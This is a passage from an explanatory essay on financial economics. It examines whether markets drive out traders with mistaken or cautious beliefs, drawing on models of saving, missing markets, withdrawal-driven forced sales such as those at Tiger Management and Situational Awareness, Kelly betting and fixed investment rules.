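| 0.3 | +0.50% | −36.39% | +5.38% | −30.51% | −7.84% | either may win |
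| 1 | +0.50% | −3.63% | +1.79% | −1.34% | +4.42% | accurate trader wins |
| 5 | +0.50% | −0.23% | +0.55% | +0.83% | +0.79% | both survive |
| 12 | +0.50% | −0.06% | +0.37% | +0.81% | −0.08% | optimist wins |

The result changes at three levels of risk aversion. Below about 0.39, traders bet so heavily that whoever falls far behind tends to fall further behind, so luck decides the winner. Between about 0.39 and 1.47, the optimist still bets too heavily to recover from falling far behind, but the accurate trader can recover.

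Between 1.47 and about 10.7, both traders survive. The optimist earns the premium and saves more when she is poor, but once she is rich, she has pushed the risky asset's price so high that the accurate trader can profit by selling it short.

When *γ* is above 10.7, the optimist wins. The accurate trader is too cautious to bet much against her. With a *γ* of 12, he holds almost none of the risky asset, and his investments still grow slightly faster than hers. But he saves less because he expects a lower return, and this reduces his wealth by more than his better investments add to it.

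### Why accuracy wins under ordinary utility

With ordinary utility, *ρ* equals *γ*, and the three terms always add up to −*ω*²/(2*γ*). This is the optimist's relative entropy divided by her risk aversion, the same rate at which mistaken traders lost ground in the coin markets. The standard deviation of growth and the premium both drop out. Raising *γ* makes the optimist bet more carefully but also makes her less willing to save, so she loses ground more slowly, but the total never becomes positive. The classical theorem therefore depends on setting *ρ* equal to *γ*, a restriction that economists adopted for convenience.

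QuantEcon proves that both traders can survive only if *γ* is greater than *ρ*, and that luck can decide the winner only if *γ* is less than *ρ*. These results hold regardless of the traders' errors or how volatile growth is. Both traders can survive even if people do not save more when they expect higher returns. For example, if the optimist's *ω* is 0.10, both survive with a *γ* of five and a *ρ* of 1.5, even though the saving term then works against her.

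Saving still helps her survive. When *ω* is 0.25 and the elasticity 1/*ρ* is 0.5, she can recover from near-extinction if *γ* exceeds 9.56. This threshold falls to 3.05 when the elasticity is 1, and to 1.45 when it is 1.5.

The economy's growth rate does not appear in any of these formulas. Borovička adds in his draft that his result holds even if total consumption is certain, as long as traders disagree about some visible random event and can bet on it. His result is therefore separate from Yan's, which needs growth or a difference in patience as well as a difference in beliefs.

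Borovička's model also partly supports De Long and colleagues' shortcut, which ignores the effect on prices of a trader with almost no money. As one trader's share of wealth becomes negligible, prices in the model do approach what they would be if the rich trader were alone. When *ρ* is one, the conditions for both traders to survive are exactly those that the shortcut gave for Kogan and colleagues' market without saving, where they were wrong. Whether the shortcut works therefore depends on when people consume.

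### Very large errors, and pessimists

Borovička claims that a trader with arbitrarily mistaken beliefs can coexist with an accurate one. As an optimist's error grows relative to the volatility of growth, the condition for both to survive approaches *ρ* < *γ*/(1 + *γ*). With a *γ* of five, any *ρ* below 0.83 is enough. As her error grows, her investments look better to her and she saves more.

Traders can save only so much, however, because consumption can't be negative. Suppose average growth is 2%, the rate of time preference is 5%, *γ* is five and *ρ* is 0.67. By QuantEcon's formulas, the accurate trader consumes about 4.4% of his wealth each period when he dominates the market. An optimist who thinks growth is 4% would want to consume 5.9 percentage points less, which would make her consumption negative. The model then has no sensible solution. Borovička rules this case out by assuming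 that people are impatient enough, so traders who make very large errors can survive only if everyone discounts the future heavily.

Pessimists find it harder to survive because they hold less of the asset that pays more. QuantEcon maps the outcomes for *γ* up to six and *ρ* up to two. An optimist with an *ω* of 0.20 coexists with an accurate rival in 49% of that area, while a pessimist with an *ω* of −0.25 does so in only 17%, all of it with *ρ* below about 0.51. These percentages are shares of the map's area, not probabilities, since nobody knows how real people's preferences are distributed across it.

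When *ρ* is below one and *γ* is at least one, a pessimist survives only by selling the risky asset short on a large scale. She then expects a high return from its fall, so she saves more. At a *ρ* of 0.67, pessimists with an *ω* of −0.1, −0.25 or −0.5 cannot recover at any *γ* that QuantEcon plots. A pessimist with an *ω* of −1 can recover if *γ* is between about 2.7 and 6.2, because her saving makes up for the money she loses on her bets.

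A mild pessimist can even win if *γ* is below one. Accurate traders with such low risk aversion hold more of the risky asset than would maximize the growth of their wealth, and her pessimism brings her closer to the growth-maximizing amount. QuantEcon's example sets *γ* to 0.5, *ρ* to one and *ω* to −0.005.

Borovička argues that both traders survive for a wide range of plausible preferences. As evidence that these preferences are plausible, he points out that economists often choose them to make their models fit asset prices. This evidence is indirect, because the models could fit for other reasons even if few people save as these preferences imply.

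### Accurate bets instead of accurate beliefs

Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, confirms the main results in a model where time moves in steps and there can be more than two traders. To describe the results simply, he calculates each trader's effective discount factor and effective beliefs, which are those that would lead a trader with logarithmic utility to make the same choices. The trader's survival index is then the logarithm of the effective discount factor minus the relative entropy of the effective beliefs, as in the original theorem.

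Effective beliefs are a mixture of what a trader believes and what the market price implies. When *γ* is two, she divides her investment in proportion to the square root of the product of her probability and the price. If she knows that heads has a 60% chance and the heads security costs 0.50, she bets as if the chance were about 55%. A rival with the same *γ* who believes the chance is 70% bets as if it were about 60%, which is almost the best possible bet, because his optimism offsets his caution.

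The price can stay at 0.50 if the economy is richer after heads than after tails, since people then pay less for the security that pays off in good times. Suppose the economy is 22% richer after heads, both traders have a *γ* of two, and *ρ* is one, so they save equally. When the accurate trader has nearly all the wealth, the price is 0.50 and her effective belief is 55%. The table gives the other effective beliefs for several rivals. The nearly broke trader's effective belief is the same whichever of the two is nearly broke.

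| Rival's belief (truth 60%) | Effective belief of whoever is nearly broke | Rival's effective belief when rich | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52.5% | 50.0% | accurate trader wins |
| 65% | 57.7% | 60.3% | rival wins |
| 70% | 60.4% | 65.6% | both survive |
| 80% | 66.7% | 76.6% | accurate trader wins |

The rival who believes 65% makes better bets than the accurate trader whichever of them is rich, so he drives her out. With a belief of 70%, he makes better bets than she does when he is poor but worse ones when he is rich, so neither can eliminate the other. At 80%, he is too optimistic for caution to correct. Dindo also found cases where the winner depends on luck, typically when *γ* is below one for both traders and the mistaken one is a pessimist.

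With ordinary utility, the accurate trader regains her advantage because her rival saves less. Suppose *ρ* is two as well, and she has nearly all the wealth. The rival who believes 70% still bets better than she does, and this gains him about 0.5% a period on her. But he now saves less because he expects a high return, so his effective discount factor is about 1.6% lower than hers. Overall, he falls behind by 1.13% a period, which is exactly half the relative entropy of his belief.

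The accurate trader is sure to win in this way only if each trader's *γ* equals their *ρ*. Dindo gives examples in which slightly changing one trader's preferences, so that the two numbers differ, lets traders with different beliefs coexist forever. He also found that these failures of selection persist when beliefs, risk aversion or the pattern of growth change a little.

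## Whether accurate traders can bet against mistaken ones and keep their capital

An accurate trader profits from a rival's mistake by taking the other side of his bet. She can't do this if no security lets them bet on the point they disagree about, or if she runs out of money before the bet pays off. In either case the rival may keep his wealth, and sometimes he also gains hers.

### A market with one asset

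Blume and Easley think missing securities offer the simplest argument for why noise traders might survive. In their example, two traders can save only by buying a single asset from a third person. The asset always returns $2 for each dollar invested. One trader knows this, while the other is always certain that the next return will be $3, no matter how many times it has been $2.

The two traders are equally patient and have a relative risk aversion of one half. People with such low risk aversion save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the mistaken trader saves three eighths of his. Both then earn the true return of 2. Her wealth halves, while his falls by only a quarter, so his wealth relative to hers grows by half every period. If they start out equally rich, her share of their joint wealth in period *t* is

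1/(1 + 1.5^(*t* − 1))

This is 40% in the second period, 2.5% in the tenth and less than 0.05% in the twentieth.

The mistaken trader loses no wealth relative to the accurate trader, because they hold the same asset and earn the same return. Selling the asset short wouldn't help the accurate trader, since she would owe exactly the return she expects.

An Arrow security that paid only if the return was 3 would reverse the outcome. He would think it certain to pay and she would think it worthless, so she would sell it to him and keep the money. If both were completely certain, she would offer unlimited amounts and the market would have no equilibrium. Blume and Easley avoid this problem in a more complicated version, where each trader thinks both returns are possible.

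For example, suppose the return is 3 in 1% of periods. She knows this, but he believes the figure is 99%. With only the one asset, his wealth still grows by about 49% a period relative to hers. With a security for each outcome, her consumption grows relative to his by a factor of about 8,000 in a typical period. The logarithmic growth rate is the relative entropy of his belief, 4.5, divided by their risk aversion of one half.

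Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and its result depends on the traders' preferences. With logarithmic utility, both traders would save the same share of their wealth whatever they expected, and neither would gain on the other. With a relative risk aversion of two, the optimist would save less than the accurate trader and fall behind by about 18% a period, but a pessimist would save more and overtake her. When traders can't bet on their disagreement, the outcome depends on how much each saves, and a mistake can either raise or lower saving.

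### Missing markets without mistakes

An accurate trader can also vanish when nobody is mistaken. *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) models two traders who both know the true odds. One has logarithmic utility and must live on her initial wealth, while the other receives an uncertain income forever. They can trade only one asset, which lasts a single period and pays in proportion to the economy's total output.

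Suppose output is equally likely to be one or two each period, and the trader with the income has a relative risk aversion of two. If the two traders are equally patient, Beker and Chattopadhyay's formulas imply that the consumption of the trader without income eventually shrinks by about 5.7% in a typical period. She vanishes even if her discount factor is 0.95 and his is 0.90. With complete markets and the same discount factors, he would vanish instead.

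She loses because the only asset she can buy is a poor bet for her. If she could buy a separate security for each level of output, she would put half her money on each. When he holds nearly all the wealth, buying the single asset amounts to putting a third of her money on high output and two thirds on low output, so she bets as if high output had a one-third chance. The relative entropy of that belief is 0.059, slightly more than her greater patience can offset.

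Blume and Easley attributed failures of selection in incomplete markets to the effect of mistaken beliefs on saving. Beker and Chattopadhyay reply that missing markets alone can cause such failures. They add that no measure of belief accuracy can determine who survives in these markets, since a trader with perfectly accurate beliefs may vanish.

They also prove a general result for two traders and one short-lived asset. Suppose the missing markets prevent the traders from fully sharing risk forever, and neither trader's forecasts keep falling further behind the other's. Then either one trader vanishes, or both come arbitrarily close to consuming nothing, again and again.

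Missing markets can also protect traders. In many economic models, incomes move among a fixed list of levels, with odds that depend only on the current level. In most such economies, when markets are missing, a trader whose income always stays above some positive amount cannot vanish. To consume almost nothing forever, she would have to keep paying nearly all her income to her creditors, but a long enough run of identical outcomes would make almost any debt of that size either grow without limit or shrink. An impatient or mistaken trader can therefore survive, even though complete markets would drive her out.

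### Borrowing limits and welfare

Adding the missing securities would help markets select accurate traders, but it might leave people worse off. In a complete market, a trader can pledge all his future income to pay for his bets. Suppose he earns one unit a period, and a promise to pay one unit next period sells for 0.95. He can then owe up to 20 units, the value of his present and future income. If his bets go badly enough that he owes all 20, his creditors take everything he earns. With a debt limit of 5 units, he could keep his debt at the limit by paying 0.25 a period, leaving him at least 0.75 to live on.

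Economists usually defend complete markets as Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. This test judges each person's prospects by their own beliefs. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) argues that the test is unsuitable when people disagree about the facts.

A proposal to renovate a pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York, illustrates the problem. Half the town wants more tourists and believes the renovation will attract them. The other half wants a more pleasant downtown and believes the tourists won't come. Everyone supports the project, yet half the town must be disappointed. The philosopher Philippe Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". A bet between two people who each expect to win is similar, because both agree to it but one must lose.

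Blume and colleagues prove that when traders disagree, trading in complete markets never produces a Pareto optimal outcome as judged by the true odds, whatever those odds are. They also prove that if traders are equally patient, no one's consumption tends to zero in an outcome that is optimal by the true odds. When market selection works, mistaken traders' consumption does tend to zero.

In one example, two traders with logarithmic utility share one unit of goods. One believes that the first of two outcomes has a 60% chance, and the other believes it has a 40% chance. They bet until each consumes 0.6 if the outcome they favor occurs and 0.4 otherwise. An even split would make both better off if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, the trader whose belief is closer to the truth gains from the bet. But the sum of their utilities is always higher with an even split,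 because the loser loses more utility by falling from 0.5 to 0.4 than the winner gains by rising from 0.5 to 0.6.

This doesn't justify banning trade. If each trader started with 0.9 units in one outcome and 0.1 in the other, they would need to trade to insure themselves. A ban would then hurt both traders much more than their bet does. A regulator doesn't know the true odds either, so Blume and colleagues simulated borrowing limits and other restrictions under many possible odds. They found that some restrictions do better than complete markets in much of the range they explored. Their case for borrowing limits depends on how often people's beliefs are badly wrong and how much weight society gives to the losers.

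### Clients who leave after losses

In the models so far, traders invest their own money, but professional investors mostly invest money for clients, who can withdraw it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny 1997) showed how withdrawals can force an accurate manager to sell when her investments are most attractive.

In their model, an asset is worth 1, and its price is certain to reach 1 in the third period. Fund managers know this but their clients don't. Pessimistic noise traders push the price down in the first period and may push it down further in the second. Clients can judge a manager only by her results, so they withdraw money after a loss. The money she manages changes according to

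new funds = old funds × (*a* × gross return on the fund + 1 − *a*)

where *a* measures how strongly clients react. If *a* is 1, they neither add nor withdraw money. If *a* is 1.2, a 10% loss reduces the fund by 12%.

Suppose managers start with 0.2 in total, and a further fall is unlikely enough that they invest all of it in the first period. The price is then 0.90. The table shows what happens if noise traders become more pessimistic and the shock grows from 0.3 to 0.4. Shleifer and Vishny worked out the case in which *a* is 1.2, and the other rows are calculated from their equations.

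| Clients' reaction | Managers' funds after the fall | Price | Units of the asset held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all losses | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| *a* = 1 | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.222 |
| *a* = 1.2 | 0.164 | 0.764 | 0.214 |
| *a* = 2 | 0.120 | 0.720 | 0.167 |
| *a* = 3 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |

Managers start with 0.222 units. When *a* is 1.2, they have to sell some of them at 0.764, although holding the asset for one more period will earn 31%. Their selling lowers the price further, which increases their losses and leads to more withdrawals. When *a* is 3, they lose all their funds one period before the price rises as they expected.

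The clients are being reasonable, since they can't tell whether a manager lost money because she lacks skill or because a good investment became cheaper, and they have no reason to trust her explanation.

Clients' reactions affect a fund's size as interest-free borrowing would. If *a* is 2, the fund grows and shrinks as if the manager had invested twice its money. Suppose she bets the Kelly stake, 20% of the fund, on the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If clients add a dollar for every dollar she wins and withdraw one for every dollar she loses, the fund changes as if she had bet 40%, so it typically shrinks instead of growing.

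Managers can protect themselves by keeping some cash. In the original example, if the chance of a further fall is 50%, they invest only 0.174 at first, which leaves the opening price at 0.874 instead of 0.90. They can also forbid withdrawals for a year or more, but clients then risk being stuck with a bad manager. Neither measure stops lenders from demanding repayment, which they usually do as soon as a fund's assets are worth little more than its debts.

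Other investors with money to spare could buy what the managers have to sell. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that enough of them would, because specialists have usually invested everything by then and outsiders don't understand the market. They also expect established funds to lose fewer clients than new ones, and so to earn more in the long run. The managers in their model still make money on average, and the model lasts only three periods, so it doesn't show that accurate managers eventually disappear.

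### Tiger Management and the dot-com boom

Julian Robertson started the Tiger funds in 1980 with $8.8 million, and by 1998 they had grown to $21 billion. He bought shares that looked cheap relative to the companies' earnings, and he refused to join the boom in internet stocks. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) found that Tiger sold virtually all its highly priced technology stocks in 1999. The returns of Tiger's Jaguar fund suggest that the fund was, on balance, betting against these stocks.

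Those stocks kept rising and clients left. In October 1999, Tiger began requiring six months' notice for withdrawals instead of three, but Jaguar still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced on March 30, 2000, that he was closing the funds. In his letter to investors, which CNNMoney (2000) published, he called the boom "a Ponzi pyramid destined for collapse" but said he couldn't predict when it would end.

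Brunnermeier and Nagel tracked the 20% of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. These stocks quadrupled in the roughly two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year.

Tiger lost capital through bad investments as well as withdrawals. According to Fortune (2022), clients began to leave after a wrong bet on the yen in 1998, and Tiger's assets then fell to $6 billion in 18 months. In his letter, Robertson put withdrawals at $7.7 billion, so investment losses must account for roughly half of the fall. He also chose to return the remaining money, although he might have kept a smaller fund going.

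Other managers did better by buying stocks they probably knew were too expensive. In the third quarter of 1999, Soros Fund Management raised highly priced technology companies from under 20% of its stock portfolio to about 60%, and its Quantum Fund attracted new money. Quantum lost clients when prices fell, but it survived. At the peak, hedge funds held 31% of their stock portfolios in this segment, compared with 21% for the market as a whole. They tended to sell individual stocks before the prices of those stocks crashed, and their technology holdings beat similar stocks by about 4.5% a quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that hedge funds understood the bubble and profited from it. Robertson was right about what the stocks were worth, but a manager whose clients could leave within months needed to know how long other people would keep buying.

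### A forced sale in 2026

Lenders, not clients, forced the hedge fund Situational Awareness to sell in July 2026. The fund, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had founded about two years earlier, had borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies. It lost about 67% that month as AI stocks fell and the software stocks it had sold short rose. According to 张's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, the fund sold about $16 billion of publicly traded holdings to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount in less than 36 hours to meet its lenders' demands for more collateral.

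A few days earlier, on July 24, Aschenbrenner had written to investors that the fall had created the most attractive opportunity since early 2025, according to 金融界's *AI投资与软件股空头仓位双双失利 传对冲基金Situational Awareness清仓全部上市股票并寻求新融资* (2026). If he was right, he had to sell at the worst time, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. But a manager who was wrong would also have had to sell, so the forced sale doesn't show whether Aschenbrenner was right.

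The fund had returned 439% in the first half of the year, so it was still up about 80% after its July loss, though clients who joined late lost heavily. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that traders make fortunes through the size, leverage and time horizon of their trades rather than by being right. On that view, the same large bets produced both the earlier gains and the July loss.

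### Firms that maximize dividends and fail

A firm can also run out of capital because it pays its investors too much. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) studies firms whose earnings vary randomly and which fail if their capital reaches zero. Each firm's owner decides how much to pay out and how much to keep as a reserve against losses.

An owner who wants to maximize the expected discounted sum of dividends pays nothing until the firm's capital reaches a certain level, then pays out everything above it. Each extra dollar of reserves makes failure less likely, but by less and less, and beyond that level the dollar is worth more to the owner as a dividend. The firm's capital therefore never rises above that level. However high the level is, a run of losses long enough to use up the capital will almost surely come eventually.

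A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can keep building reserves, so it has a chance of lasting forever. Suppose a firm earns an average of $1 million a year with a standard deviation of $2 million, and investors discount future dividends at 5% a year. The best policy is to pay out any reserves above about $8.4 million. The table compares this policy with two steadier ones for a firm that starts with $8.4 million.

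| Dividend policy | Expected discounted dividends | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $8.4 million | $20.0 million | 0% |
| $0.9 million a year | $14.2 million | 34% |
| $0.5 million a year | $9.4 million | 88% |

The maximizing firm lasts about 120 years on average, so its failure, though certain, may be far off. It is also by far the best investment of the three, but the other two are still worth more than the capital they need. Investors will fund those two as well unless competition for capital raises the required return to the highest that any firm can offer, in which case they will fund only maximizers.

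If new firms of each kind keep arriving, maximizers eventually fail as fast as new ones appear, so their number levels off, while the number of firms that never fail keeps growing. If one firm of each kind started every year, there would eventually be about 120 maximizers, and the number of firms paying $0.5 million a year would grow by about 88 every century.

Dutta and Radner's result depends on firms being unable to raise new money after heavy losses. If refinancing were cheap, investors could save a maximizing firm with good prospects, but Dutta and Radner suggest that it is too costly. One reason might be that investors, like Shleifer and Vishny's clients, see only the losses and can't tell whether a firm deserves more money.

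## Whether cautious investors are driven out

According to Blume and Easley's theorem, markets do not drive out a trader who knows the odds but bets cautiously, as long as her caution comes from ordinary risk aversion and the theorem's other conditions hold. The theorem does not cover traders who are cautious out of habit, self-doubt or fear of unknown odds. These traders tend to keep their share of wealth if prices come to match the true odds, but otherwise they usually have to save more than their rivals to keep up.

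### Growing richer while losing share

A cautious trader's share of total wealth can shrink even while her own wealth grows. Suppose a bookmaker always offers even money on heads for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting 20% of wealth each time, the Kelly stake, gives the highest long-run growth rate. A bettor who stakes half that much keeps about three quarters of that growth rate. Her wealth grows without limit, but the ratio of her wealth to a full Kelly bettor's halves about every 136 bets.

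| Share of wealth staked | Share of maximum growth kept | Bets until wealth halves relative to a Kelly bettor's | Extra wealth she must retain per bet to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 61 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 75% | 136 | 0.5% |
| 15% | 94% | 539 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 73% | 129 | 0.5% |

The last column shows that she could close the gap with a small cut in her consumption. If the Kelly bettor consumes 5% of her wealth after each bet, the half Kelly bettor keeps pace by consuming about 4.5%. Betting 1.5 times the Kelly stake reduces growth slightly more than betting half of it, and it brings much larger swings in wealth.

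A half Kelly bettor's wealth grows more slowly than a full Kelly bettor's, but it is less likely to fall sharply. The chance that it ever falls to half its starting level is about 10%, compared with about 45% for a full Kelly bettor.

Smaller stakes also protect a bettor who overrates her knowledge. The bettor who believes that heads has a 70% chance loses money at her Kelly stake of 40%, but if she halves it to 20%, she bets the best possible stake.

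### Samuelson's objection

Some writers on gambling and investment recommended the Kelly rule to everyone with a long horizon, because it almost surely beats any essentially different rule eventually. Paul Samuelson objected in 1971 that this does not make it the best rule for everyone. A person more averse to risk than the Kelly bettor may reasonably prefer a smaller stake, however many bets she expects to make.

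In the coin example, a full Kelly bettor is ahead of a half Kelly bettor about 81% of the time after 300 bets and about 94% of the time after 1,000. But a person with a relative risk aversion of two, whose utility is minus one divided by her wealth, gains nothing from betting the full Kelly stake. Each bet raises her wealth by 20% with probability 0.6 and lowers it by 20% with probability 0.4. This multiplies the average of one divided by wealth by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8, which is exactly one, so her expected utility is the same as if she didn't bet.

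Suppose she starts with $100 and plays 300 times. Betting the full stake typically leaves her with more than four times as much money as betting half of it. Yet she would accept a certain $100 instead of betting the full stake, and would want about $2,100 to give up betting half, because the rare runs that leave her nearly broke matter more to her than the typical run.

Samuelson's argument concerns what people should do, but selection depends on what happens to their money, and the two can conflict. Blume and Easley point out that a trader with a rational portfolio rule can lose everything to traders whose rules no rational person would follow. In the example, the person is right to stake about 10% at the bookmaker's fixed odds, but her share of wealth still tends to zero if full Kelly bettors save as much as she does.

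### When prices respond

In a market, the even-money odds do not last, because the traders' own bets move the price. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that a trader who stakes a fraction *λ* of the Kelly amount bets as if she put a weight of *λ* on her own belief and the rest on the market price. The traders in Dindo and Massari's model who partly defer to the market bet the same way. The price is then the average of the traders' own beliefs, weighted by wealth multiplied by *λ*, so a half Kelly trader has half as much influence on the price as a full Kelly trader with the same money.

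Suppose three equally rich traders bet on the 60% coin and reinvest everything. A bold trader knows the odds and follows the Kelly rule. A cautious trader also knows the odds but stakes half the Kelly amount. A mistaken trader follows the Kelly rule but believes the chance of heads is 50%. The opening price of the heads security is (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5)/2.5, or 0.56. At that price, the cautious trader bets like a Kelly trader who believes the chance of heads is 58%.

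| Trader | Bets as if heads had a chance of | Share multiplied by, after heads | After tails | Average log growth of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 1.071 | 0.909 | +0.33% |
| Cautious | 58% | 1.036 | 0.955 | +0.24% |
| Mistaken | 50% | 0.893 | 1.136 | −1.69% |

The cautious trader gains a larger share of wealth. A trader's share grows on average when her bets are more accurate than the price, and the cautious trader's bets always are, because they lie between the price and the truth.

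The cautious trader still falls behind the bold one, but only by about 0.08% a period, compared with 0.5% at the bookmaker's odds. As the mistaken trader loses money, the price approaches 0.60, where neither of the other two wants to bet. The gap per period shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of the error in the price.

The total the cautious trader loses to the bold trader is also limited. Each flip multiplies her share by the average of one and the bold trader's multiplier. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so if the bold trader's share has grown by a factor *g*, hers has grown by at least √*g*. Once the mistaken trader's money is gone, the other two hold everything, so the cautious trader has at least 43%, whatever order the heads and tails came in. If she stakes a fraction *λ* of the Kelly amount, her share grows by at least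 *g* raised to the power *λ*. Even if she stakes only a tenth of the Kelly amount, she ends up with at least about 36%, more than the third she started with.

A theorem by Beygelzimer and colleagues shows why the bold trader's advantage must eventually end. A full Kelly trader's log wealth grows by exactly as much as her forecasts beat the price. She can never own more than all the wealth in the market, so if she starts with a third of it, her total advantage over the price can never exceed log 3, about 1.1, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

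The cautious half Kelly trader's survival depends on the price reaching 0.60, and two things could prevent that. First, new mistaken traders might keep arriving. If they held the price at 0.56 forever, her wealth would halve relative to the bold trader's about every 840 periods. Second, the economy might be richer after heads, which would keep the price of the heads security below the true probability of heads. If output is 22% higher after heads and the bold trader holds nearly all the wealth, the price settles at about 0.55. The cautious trader then keeps betting too little on heads, and her relative wealth halves about every 570 periods unless she saves more.

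### Traders who simply buy the market

A trader with a *λ* of zero gives her own opinion no weight. She holds the same mix of assets as the market, like an index fund, so if everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, her share of total wealth never changes.

Massari studied this kind of trader in markets where people choose how much to save. His "Follow the Market" trader adopts the odds implied by current prices as her belief. Total resources are constant, and everyone has the same discount factor and the same constant relative risk aversion *γ*. If one of the other traders takes the lead for good, she survives, because disagreement fades and her saving comes to match everybody else's. If the lead keeps changing forever among traders with clearly different beliefs, she takes over the market when *γ* is above one, keeps a constant share when it equals one, and vanishes when it is below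 one.

For example, suppose an equally rich optimist and pessimist bet on a fair coin, with the optimist believing the chance of heads is two thirds and the pessimist believing it is one third. Both expect to profit from the other's mistake. If *γ* is two, this expectation makes them save less than a trader who follows the market, and by Massari's formulas that trader's share grows by 1.5% in that period. If *γ* is one half, the expectation makes them save more, and her share falls by 10%. Her bets relative to the market are the same in both cases, so whether she gains or loses depends only on the difference in saving.

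### Caution as a sign of self-doubt

Practitioners usually defend fractional Kelly as a way to limit risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues also defend it on the grounds that the price contains information. Suppose a trader bases her belief on 20 observed flips and thinks the market's price reflects another 60. If she pools the evidence, her own view gets a weight of 20/80, so she should stake a quarter of the Kelly amount. Most people would do well to defer to the market this much. The paper cites an online sports forecasting contest in which the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

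A trader who doesn't know how much to trust her own view over the market price can learn how much weight to give each. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest starting with equal weights and shifting weight toward whichever forecasts better. Her wealth is then always at least half of what it would have been if she had followed the better of the two from the start.

Widespread caution can make market prices less stable, however. In a simulation, 100 traders with random beliefs between zero and one bet repeatedly on an event with a 50% chance. When all of them used the full Kelly rule, the price tracked the observed frequency of the event almost exactly. When all of them staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread, but the price kept swinging after the frequency had settled. The price behaved like an average in which the weight on past outcomes fell by about 4% each period,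 halving after 17 periods.

In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, Innocenti and Rozzi (2026) studied a related kind of caution in how people interpret evidence. Their agents receive signals about an event, but only one group knows how reliable the signals are. "Conformist" agents choose whichever interpretation brings their belief closer to the population's average. This makes their beliefs less erratic, but they also take on any error in the average. In simulations, they became the most common type in every version of the model. Under-confident agents, whose beliefs tend to stay moderate, did better when the event was hard to predict, and over-confident agents did better when it was easy to predict.

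In that model, agents leave according to how inaccurate their beliefs are, and no wealth changes hands. New agents of random types also replace those who leave, which helps every type persist. So the results support deferring to the consensus as a way of forecasting, but they don't show that doing so would make money in a market.

### Which fixed rules win

Traders with fixed rules ignore prices, so they keep betting even when the price is right. Blume and Easley (1992) studied which of these rules wins in markets for Arrow securities. The winning rule saves at least as large a share of wealth as any other trader's rule and divides the savings in proportion to the true probabilities. If one trader's rule makes her share of wealth grow faster than everyone else's, she ends up with everything, and prices become what they would be if she were alone. On the 60% coin, a trader who always puts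 55% of her money on heads and 45% on tails falls behind the winning rule by about 0.5% a period. That gap stays the same however accurate prices become, so her share of wealth shrinks to zero in a market where a half Kelly trader would survive.

*Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues, 2002) extended this to assets that pay something in several outcomes, including markets in which traders cannot make every bet. In the model, traders reinvest all their wealth and cannot sell short, and each asset lasts one period. The winning rule, *λ**, gives each asset a share of the portfolio equal to its expected share of total payoffs, given the current state of the world.

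Suppose a factory provides 80% of all payoffs after heads and 20% after tails, and a farm provides the rest. With a 60% chance of heads, the factory's expected share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. A trader who follows the winning rule, *λ**, puts 56% of her wealth in the factory and 44% in the farm, whatever their prices. A rival who splits his money equally loses about 0.25% a period when the *λ** trader holds nearly all the wealth. If the rival holds nearly all of it instead, the *λ** trader gains about 1.2% a period.

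The *λ** trader cannot drive out someone who holds the market portfolio, because that person's share stays constant. Amir and colleagues therefore need a further condition, that the *λ** trader's portfolio differs from the market's by more than some fixed amount in a lasting fraction of periods. Her share tends to one at an exponential rate if and only if this condition holds. If other traders' combined holdings come to resemble hers, she can no longer profit at their expense. Similarly, the half Kelly trader survives because the bold trader stops gaining on her once their bets coincide.

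Blume and Easley report that Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé showed in 2006 that the same rule is also evolutionarily stable. In a market where everybody follows it, a newcomer with a little money and a different fixed rule cannot increase their share of wealth. The same rule wins in these papers, but they compare only portfolios, because everyone in their models consumes the same share of wealth. A trader with a slightly worse rule who saves a little more could beat one who follows the winning rule.

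### Rules that react to prices

When investment rules depend on prices, there may be no overall winner. Bottazzi and Dindo (2014), in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, studied traders who choose their portfolios based on current or past prices and cannot foresee future ones. A rule can take over only if its portfolio is more accurate than its rivals' at the prices that result when its own user is rich enough to set them. Two rules may both pass this test, in which case luck or the starting position decides the winner, or both may fail it, in which case neither can eliminate the other.

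Prices can also fail to settle when traders overreact to them. Suppose one trader holds all the wealth and bases her portfolio on the last price. If she responds to a price that is one cent too high by bidding 1.5 cents too little, the next price will be 1.5 cents too low and the one after that 2.25 cents too high. The errors keep growing until her rule changes. The price settles only if her response to each error is smaller than the error itself. A rule can therefore have the fastest growth at every constant price and still fail to produce a stable market.

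Bottazzi and Dindo describe the S-rule, a price-sensitive version of the Kelly rule that avoids the first problem. When a trader uses it, long-run equilibria with wrong prices become unstable, but the equilibrium in which assets are priced at their expected payoffs never becomes unstable. Without such a trader, selection among price-sensitive rules can leave prices wrong indefinitely.

### Fear of unknown odds

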